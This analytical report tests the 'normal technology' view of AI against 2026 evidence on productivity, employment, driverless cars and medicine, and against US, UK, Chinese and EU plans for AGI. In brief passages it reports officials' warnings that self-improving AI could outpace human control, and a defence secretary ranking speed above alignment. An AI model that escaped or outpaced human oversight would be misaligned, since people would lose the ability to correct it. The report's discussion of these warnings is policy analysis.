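Economists disagree about whether AI's gains have reached the national statistics. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the productivity take-off was "finally visible" (Fortune, 2026). The American government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and if fewer people produced the same output, each produced more. Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first thought that the gains found in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national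 data, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

Using data on individual industries, Cakir Melek and Miller found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) that a few industries account for most of the rise in American productivity since late 2022, and that AI adoption explains little of the change. Carollo, Crane and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, that the rise probably has causes that predate generative AI. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

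Some evidence points the other way. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. The paper does not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Productive industries may adopt new tools sooner.

Effects on employment are even harder to find. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% reported an increase in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over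 the next three.

Some groups have probably fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that copywriters and translators had lost a substantial number of jobs. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers and on a few narrow occupations. Employer surveys could easily miss such effects, because an employer who hires two graduates instead of four may not count that as cutting jobs.

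The evidence on wages is thinner. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepts that its economic effects look normal so far. Thompson observed that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Such averages can't show what wages would have been without AI, and they can rise while some workers lose out. Rinehart (2026) pointed out in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit most from using it.

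The economic record so far is about what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Many people who expect AGI soon would expect the same record, because they think the upheaval comes after AGI arrives. The evidence to 2026 counts strongly against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but much less against predictions of it for 2030.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI spreading slowly in a regulated industry. They have been in development for more than two decades. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, or roughly one for every 600 or 700 US residents.

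Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). The company has an interest in the result, but data from this much real driving is much better evidence than a laboratory test.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo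 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The freeway ban is strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety limits the speed of deployment. Waymo could show a low average injury rate, but regulators also cared about rare mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make, and a lower average would not have addressed that concern.

Still, the two decades may be a poor guide to how fast driverless cars will spread from now on. Most of that time went into making the cars safe enough to carry the public. Waymo can add taxis in a city without reorganising the city's workplaces, so expansion could be much faster than development was, provided that regulators allow it and the freeway problems can be fixed.

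### Medicine

In medicine, AI can do far more in studies than doctors use it for. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test in which its diagnostic system and generalist doctors diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

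The results are striking, but simulated patients can't forget to mention a symptom or be harmed by an unnecessary test. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a trial in ordinary clinics before concluding much about the system's value to patients.

Breast cancer screening has had such a trial in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening by radiologists with AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms, as Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (2026). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, though that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial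 showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the news service ecancer.

A health service now has good reason to adopt AI for cancer screening, at least if it runs its screening as Sweden does. Most of the remaining work is the sort that Narayanan and Kapoor call a bottleneck: buying the software, checking it on local patients and deciding who is responsible for a missed cancer.

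In the Census survey, 25.3% of American healthcare and social assistance businesses were using AI on 1 November 2026, slightly more than the 25.0% for all businesses. If regulation slowed every use of AI, healthcare should be well behind. The figure doesn't show how common AI is in medical care, though, because the question covers any business function and the sector includes child care. A clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

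The premise therefore holds better for particular tasks than for whole industries. A regulated industry can adopt AI quickly for paperwork but slowly for decisions that could kill someone. Even this has exceptions, since hospitals installed Epic's sepsis tool before outsiders had tested it.

### Software and office work

Software is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI always spreads slowly. Computer-related occupations are among the heaviest users of AI in the St. Louis survey, along with business and finance. AI developers have adopted AI most extensively, with Claude writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that 58% of information and communication firms in Britain use AI, a far higher share than in hotels and restaurants.

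There are also early signs of economic effects. Output per worker in the American information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. It was already growing unusually fast, by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. Some of the acceleration may come from selling AI services rather than using them. The information sector is also the only one in which fewer than 92% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their number of employees.

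Programming is easy to change partly because programmers can often test AI-written code within minutes and undo mistakes before any customer sees them. Many can also choose their own tools, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that jobs with a lot of autonomy often had more AI use than researchers had predicted from the tasks involved. Narayanan and Kapoor did say that AI would affect different sectors on different timescales, so fast adoption in software doesn't refute them, but it does make "decades" a poor planning assumption for this part of the economy.

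Clerical work is the most useful sector to watch next. Researchers expected AI to affect it heavily because much of it is handling text, but adoption has fallen short of their predictions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and workers' modest technical skills may be slowing adoption. These obstacles are much easier to remove than the risk of a fatal crash or a missed cancer. If clerical workers still use AI lightly in a few years, when the tools are better and cheaper, the case for slow diffusion will be much stronger. If their use catches up with that of programmers, governments will have less time to prepare for changes in office employment than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

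## Which government plans assumed that AGI was near?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies mainly to governments that bet on AGI. Of the main AI plans that the United States, Britain and China produced between October 2024 and November 2026, only one clearly depended on AGI arriving soon, and it was a nonbinding recommendation to Congress. The others were mostly about adopting AI faster than rivals, or about preparing for dangers without assuming a particular date.

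One way to tell whether officials were betting on AGI arriving soon is to ask whether the measure they proposed would be a waste if AGI did not arrive until 2045. If it would still be worth having, they were not making that bet, however often they mentioned AGI. By this test, a remark such as Ursula von der Leyen's in a 2025 budget speech, that AI would approach human reasoning within a year, does not count as a plan.

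### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the best human minds at every task.

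They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment the Pentagon's top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

This proposal contains all four beliefs that "planning for AGI" can combine. The commissioners named no year, but calling for a race suggests they thought AGI was near, since there is little reason to race for something 20 years away. "Acquiring" AGI implies that there is a recognisable point at which a country has it. Coming first would justify a national emergency effort only if AGI's effects were sudden or the lead lasted.

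The proposal would also be a poor plan if AGI did not arrive until 2045, because the government would spend heavily on chips that would be obsolete long before they were useful, and on methods that might turn out to be the wrong ones.

Someone who expects AGI soon could reply that the original Manhattan Project was also a gamble. American leaders did not know whether an atomic bomb would work, and they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany was in fact far from building one, but that mistake did not make the project useless, because it still produced a weapon. An AGI project that was wrong about its rival would be harder to defend if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AGI had no immediate effect comparable to a bomb's.

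### What Biden's officials believed and what they wrote

President Joe Biden had set out his own policy a month earlier in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was mainly about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of these models before release, and told intelligence agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. Both measures would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2045.

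Some people around Biden had much more dramatic expectations. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The commission's proposal contains the same three ideas, along with a fourth, that AGI is a definite point that can be reached. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, later described his own expectations in an interview.

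The article argues against the idea of an AI race with China, so its author had a reason to stress how widespread that idea was. Still, it shows that people can write a plan that is more cautious than their own views. For example, an official who privately expects AGI in three years can sign a memorandum that someone with no view on AGI would also sign.

Those private expectations affected chip export policy most. Transformer reports that American officials settled on slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips, so that the United States would reach AGI first. Yet the administration had imposed its first sweeping controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some of the officials responsible were already worried about advanced AI, but the controls also had ordinary military purposes, such as denying China's armed forces better computers. Belief in imminent AGI probably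 made the policy stricter and more urgent.

### Trump's race

President Donald Trump kept the idea of a race but changed its goal. His administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, and its opening line put the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". In *Beyond the Space Race*, an article for the Stimson Center think tank, Burrows counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, including removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the government.

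David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning the AI race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country wins that kind of race by getting others to use its products, not by reaching AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

The Trump administration's view of AI adoption is surprisingly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In one passage of its plan, the administration identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption by large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of good models. They differ over what to do about it, but whoever wrote that passage was not counting on AGI to remove the bottleneck.

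Burrows objects that AI has no finish line. In the space race, everyone could see who had reached orbit or landed on the Moon, but AI improves continuously and offers no such moment. The objection is strong against the commission's proposal but weaker against Sacks, because a government can measure market share. A lead in market share is never final, though, since customers can switch.

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That clearly states the belief in a lasting lead, but the document never mentions AGI.

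Its instructions are mostly about adopting AI. Trump gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several companies, partly to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. He also asked for a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on, and for contracts that would stop any company from switching off a system that American forces depend on.

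None of this requires AGI to be near. The promise of an "enduring" advantage is harder to defend, because a lead is hard to keep if rivals can copy a model's abilities. The White House seems to recognize this risk, since Trump ordered agencies to help AI companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which rivals train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones.

A government can also hurry without believing in AGI. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that put speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as writing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against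 an AGI deadline does not apply to this reasoning, because Hegseth's deadline comes from competition with other armed forces.

The Pentagon also has bottlenecks. It had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but the GAO found that the office in charge of responsible AI use was struggling with staffing and with coordination between departments.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress has made modest provision for AGI in law. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). The proposal became law that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act, under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

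The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates a committee co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It also has to study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, how to defend against it, and how commanders could override an AI.

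Congress asked for forecasts "across multiple time horizons", so the committee can consider AGI arriving in 2028 or much later. The request mentions AGI without assuming that it is near. The schedule is odd in either case, though, because the committee must report by 31 January 2027 and expires at the end of that year. It would have just disbanded if AGI arrived in 2028, and its report would be long out of date if AGI arrived in 2045.

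Section 1533 of the same act suggests that Congress did not expect AGI within two years. It gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans.

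Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to object to this than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Britain's tipping point

British officials have preferred to plan for several futures. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, a system has become so generally capable that nobody can evaluate all its uses. In another, AI falls short of expectations. Ministers are meant to check a policy against these different futures instead of assuming that one of them will happen.

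In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, still presented AI mainly as a question of who would benefit. He raised worries about communities left behind, concentrated wealth and children's safety online (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026).

His successor, Andy Burnham, went much further on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He meant AI recursively improving itself with little or no human involvement. He gave no date, but CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

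Burnham wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

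Burnham's advisers were less certain than he sounded. He published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models, had sent him the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders thought AI could outrun people's ability to control it, though they remained highly uncertain. The institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day Burnham spoke, says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

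Burnham therefore warns of a threshold that may be near and whose effects may be sudden, but the threshold is not AGI. It is also easier to observe than AGI, since inspectors with access to a company could measure how much of its research is done by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to their argument, so they cannot dismiss Burnham's warning as they would a forecast of AGI.

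Most of Burnham's measures pass the 2045 test. The government has put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham said that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which AI tools appeared to have enabled, showed why it matters to keep people safe at home. The compact was only partly a response to the new warning, because Burnham was already planning an international agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that plan in September, two months before the letter. A belief that self-improving AI is close explains the urgency, but reporting rules and independent checks would be useful without that belief.

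### China's plans for adoption

China's public plans offer little evidence that it is racing to AGI. Such evidence would strengthen American officials' case for racing as well. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Its deadlines are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices meant to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

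The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less like an end goal. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor make similar comparisons.

Public plans are incomplete evidence, because a government could keep an AGI programme secret. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have also said they want to build AGI. But Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a large state programme would need to do and which would be hard to hide.

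### The plans compared

Narayanan and Kapoor's critique is strongest against the commission's Manhattan Project and against chip controls to the extent that officials justified them by citing a race to AGI. It is much weaker against the other measures. In the table, a measure "needs a near date" when it would make little sense if AGI arrived in 2045.

| Document | Date | Beliefs adopted | Main measures | Needs a near date? |
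|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's national security memorandum | October 2024 | American leadership matters; no AGI date | Model testing, protection from spies | No |
| US-China commission's recommendation | November 2024 | All four, with the near date implied | Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | An advantage worth racing for | Deregulation, data centres, adoption | No |
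| China's AI+ initiative | August 2025 | None | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | No |
| US defence act, section 1535 | December 2025 | AGI is possible, at no set date | Steering committee and report | No |
| China's five-year plan | March 2026 | None; general AI is worth exploring | Research into possible paths | No |
| Trump's national security memorandum | June 2026 | Lasting advantage | Faster buying and use of AI | No |
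| Burnham's statement | November 2026 | A threshold that may be near, with possibly sudden effects | Manchester Compact, Cabinet committee, cyber defence | Mostly no |

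## Did officials take their timelines from AI developers?

Some officials repeated AI developers' timelines, but there is little sign that they made major decisions because of them. In Washington, companies seem to have had more lasting success persuading officials that the United States was in a race with China than persuading them that AGI was near.

Listening to developers is not uncritical in itself. The head of an AI company sees new models months before the public does and knows how much computing power is on order, so an official who ignored such people would miss useful information. Four questions help to judge whether an official handled a forecast well:

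1. Whose forecast did the official use?
2. Did that person stand to gain if others believed it?
3. Did the official look for evidence against it?
4. Would a decision have been different without it?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to planning for AGI is mostly about decisions, since a careless sentence in a speech does little harm if nobody spends money or writes a law because of it.

### Von der Leyen's "next year"

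In the best-documented case, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "some expect" AI models to approach human reasoning within a year, but she did not say who (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

By 20 May, von der Leyen had stopped hedging. She told the Annual EU Budget Conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

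The Commission president was arguing for a flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and she added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next cycle. The passage appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. That headline is stronger than her claim that AI would approach human reasoning, since an AI could do so and still be unable to do most human jobs.

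The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the statement and waited about three months for an answer. The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four experts, as L'Indipendente reported in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). Three of the experts were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a computer science professor at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner.

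On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They included psychologists, sociologists and ethicists as well as computer scientists, as CADE noted in *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. Within a week more than 200 people had signed. The signatories called the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in the text that the blogger peberanek reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They also asked the Commission to check companies' claims about AI and seek impartial scientific evidence.

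The main paragraphs of the letter name the three executives but leave out Bengio. He doesn't run a company that sells AI, so the omission made the Commission's sourcing look worse than it was.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios instead of guessing the future.

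The reply was only partly fair. Von der Leyen had argued for flexibility and had not said "human-level AI". But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, and she described one scenario rather than several.

The disclosure caused a second dispute when the ICCL found that at least one link in it had come from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission answered that its staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight", as RTÉ reported in *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

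Given the link, staff may have looked for some of the sources after the ICCL asked for them. If so, the list includes sources that the Commission found later to support the claim, and von der Leyen and her speechwriters may not have read them by May.

### Was she right?

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than its critics expected. By December 2026, the best AI models matched or beat specialists on many reasoning problems that have a checkable answer. In Microsoft's test on very hard medical cases, for example, its system far outscored the doctors. If "approach human reasoning" means performance on problems like these, she was right about 2026, and so were the developers she relied on. The claim is much harder to defend if it means having the judgment to run a hospital department or the ability to learn a new job unaided.

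The scientists were therefore too confident when they called the statement inaccurate. They had good reason to say that the executives' financial interests warranted an independent check, but someone with a financial stake can still forecast correctly.

The sourcing was weak, even though the forecast turned out fairly accurate. Three of the four named experts would profit if governments and investors believed that powerful AI was close. Bengio would not, but the Commission named nobody who doubted the forecast, though such people were easy to find. The forecast's accuracy also doesn't excuse the Commission for changing "some expect" to "we expect", which turned other people's opinion into its own.

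The Commission has also been careless with evidence about AI on subjects other than AGI. Its research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, claimed that AI boosts patents, and the Commission cited a feature article in *Nature* as support. Science|Business found that the article did not mention AI's effect on patents. This suggests a general weakness in checking claims about AI as much as a special trust in developers' timelines.

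It is harder to show that von der Leyen's forecast changed a decision. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), written by two of the letter's organisers, tries to do so. Its best evidence is a sentence in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says that the next generation of models should bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also cites the Commission's plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the Commission's own text-generating tool, GPT@EC, which will cost about €7 million over three years.

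GPT@EC is a tool for staff to use now, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether AGI is near. More data centres could serve hospitals and factories that use ordinary AI. The "gigafactories" that von der Leyen promised in Paris, very large computing centres for training very large models, are a stronger candidate for a policy that depends on AGI being near. But she announced them three months before the budget speech, as a way to give European companies and researchers the computing power they needed. She also said that Europe should focus on getting industry to adopt AI.

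Von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget barely needed a forecast. If nobody knows what technology will look like in seven years, a flexible budget is sensible even if AI approaches human reasoning only in 2050. The speech is a clear case of poor sourcing, but it is a poor example of planning for AGI because she used a bold prediction to support a cautious conclusion.

### What did Biden's adviser rely on?

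The evidence from Washington is less complete, because nobody has published a list of sources like the Commission's. Much of the public record is Ezra Klein's March 2025 interview with Biden's former adviser Ben Buchanan, published by New York Times Opinion as *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*.

Klein said that people in AI labs, researchers who follow the labs' work and former White House officials had all been telling him that AGI was a couple of years away. He wanted to talk to Buchanan partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI lab. The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence if they are all watching the same models and test results.

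Buchanan gave the trend in the technology as his reason. He said it was consistent for an official to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that a transformative technology was coming soon without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. A trend is better evidence than an executive's word because other people can check it. But developers build the models and often publish the scores on the graph, so officials would need their own measurements to be fully independent. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that even an accurate line of benchmark scores can't be used to predict when the effects on society will come.

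Buchanan had also formed some of his views long before developers' forecasts became popular. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said he arrived at the White House in 2021 already believing that AI would matter greatly for national security and that computing power would be central. He could not prove either then, and he thinks events have since proved him right. Although he was judging his own record, the 2021 date makes it unlikely that he simply picked up these beliefs from the publicity that followed ChatGPT.

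Buchanan was more cautious about decisions than the episode's title suggests. He told Klein that Biden's officials were laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office. Klein, frustrated, asked why the government had done little more than request safety data from companies if the most important technology in history was two or three years away. Buchanan answered that officials need some understanding of what they are doing before they act.

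Buchanan made an exception for export controls on chips, which he called "a robustly good thing" because they would gain time. The controls also had military uses that didn't depend on AGI. But an extra year or two matters most if something dramatic is about to happen, so the measure he was most sure about was also the one his timeline supported most strongly.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, replied in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He thought there was almost no chance of AGI within two or three years. Current systems, in his view, still lacked four abilities that he had listed in a book in 2001:

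- applying an abstract rule to examples unlike those in the training data
- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up
- understanding complex sentences

In one of his examples, OpenAI's o1-mini model failed to multiply very long numbers, a task any good scientific calculator can do. Researchers had not found a principled solution to any of the four problems in a quarter century of work, so he thought they were very unlikely to solve all four by 2028.

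Marcus also objected that, apart from one good experience with an AI research tool, Klein expected AGI soon mainly because people in industry and government had told him so. He faulted the interview for leaving out reports that OpenAI's next big model was late and disappointing, remarks by industry insiders that just making models larger was bringing diminishing returns, and the industry's long record of broken promises, such as those about driverless cars.

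This is a strong criticism of a journalist for presenting imminent AGI as close to settled. We learn less from it about Buchanan or the Biden White House, because one interview can't show which evidence officials read in private. Marcus praised Buchanan for urging humility, then added a correction after Klein emailed him. Klein thought Buchanan had been uncertain about what to do, not about when AGI would come. Marcus accepted that Klein might well be right.

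Marcus's technical case has weakened since then. He relied heavily on the poor reception of GPT-4.5, released shortly before he wrote, but later models improved far more than one would have expected from that release. His forecast runs to early 2028, though, so it could still prove correct under a demanding definition of AGI. He also has an interest of his own, having long promoted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, as an undervalued alternative to relying on language models alone.

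Marcus argued that chip controls and huge infrastructure investments "rest almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is near. That overstates the case for chip controls, which also have military purposes. He is more persuasive when he says that nobody in the interview explained what a six-month lead in AGI would achieve. It could bring an unbeatable weapon or "a modest uptick in GDP", and an official who wants to spend heavily on a lead should be able to say which is more likely.

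### What did researchers think at the time?

Von der Leyen's staff could have found contrary evidence in a survey of 475 AI researchers by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) discussed the survey two months before her budget speech.

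The question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2028 from a new approach, or answered "likely" and expected it in 2060. The answers therefore don't fully support Salvaggio's title. The survey also reflects researchers' views of methods from early 2025 or before, which developers have since changed. It shows that the executives' optimism was far from a consensus when von der Leyen spoke, but an official in December 2026 can't use it to judge how close AGI is.

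In the same survey, 77% of respondents said designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should take priority over pursuing AGI directly. Someone who expected AGI very soon could easily share this view, because it is about what researchers ought to do.

Salvaggio also objected that the definition of AGI shifted during the Klein interview. It began as AI that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, only better. It then became "extraordinarily capable" systems, and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio pointed out that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would satisfy the last definition. An official who hears "two to three years" needs to know which definition the speaker has in mind, because the most demanding one could take much longer to meet than the least demanding.

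### Companies, funders and former staff

Officials can also pick up a timeline from the people around them without quoting a chief executive. Transformer's 2026 investigation is the most detailed account of how this may have happened in Washington.

The article's author disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the publication's primary funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy is one of the organisations whose influence the article describes, so the author had a reason to treat it gently. The article names the foundation anyway, which counts in its favour, but its account still needs support from other evidence.

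According to the article, Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic, which hired the foundation's founder and former chief executive in 2025.

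Some people moved between these organisations and the government. According to the article, several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the 2022 chip controls. They included Buchanan and Jason Matheny. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford and worked for a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2021 that commission recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

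Klein was right that Buchanan did not come from an AI lab, but Buchanan's community shared funders and ideas with some of the labs. Those ties are different from repeating a company's marketing. Matheny was studying existential risk before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. People in government and at the labs may have reached similar conclusions because they had read and worried about the same things for years.

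The grants and careers show that people who expected AGI soon had good access to the White House, but not that this access changed anyone's mind, since an administration already worried about AI would have hired people who shared the worry. They also suggest that officials risked missing contrary evidence. If an official's advisers, fellows and favourite think tanks share most of their assumptions, the official may hear several apparently independent opinions and never meet a well-informed critic.

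### The race was the easier sale

The idea of a race with China is older than most of the talk about imminent AGI. It took hold in American policy circles in 2017, after China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones, an argument that didn't depend on AGI.

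In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Later appeals mostly relied on the race with China alone. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid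 for their campaign website.

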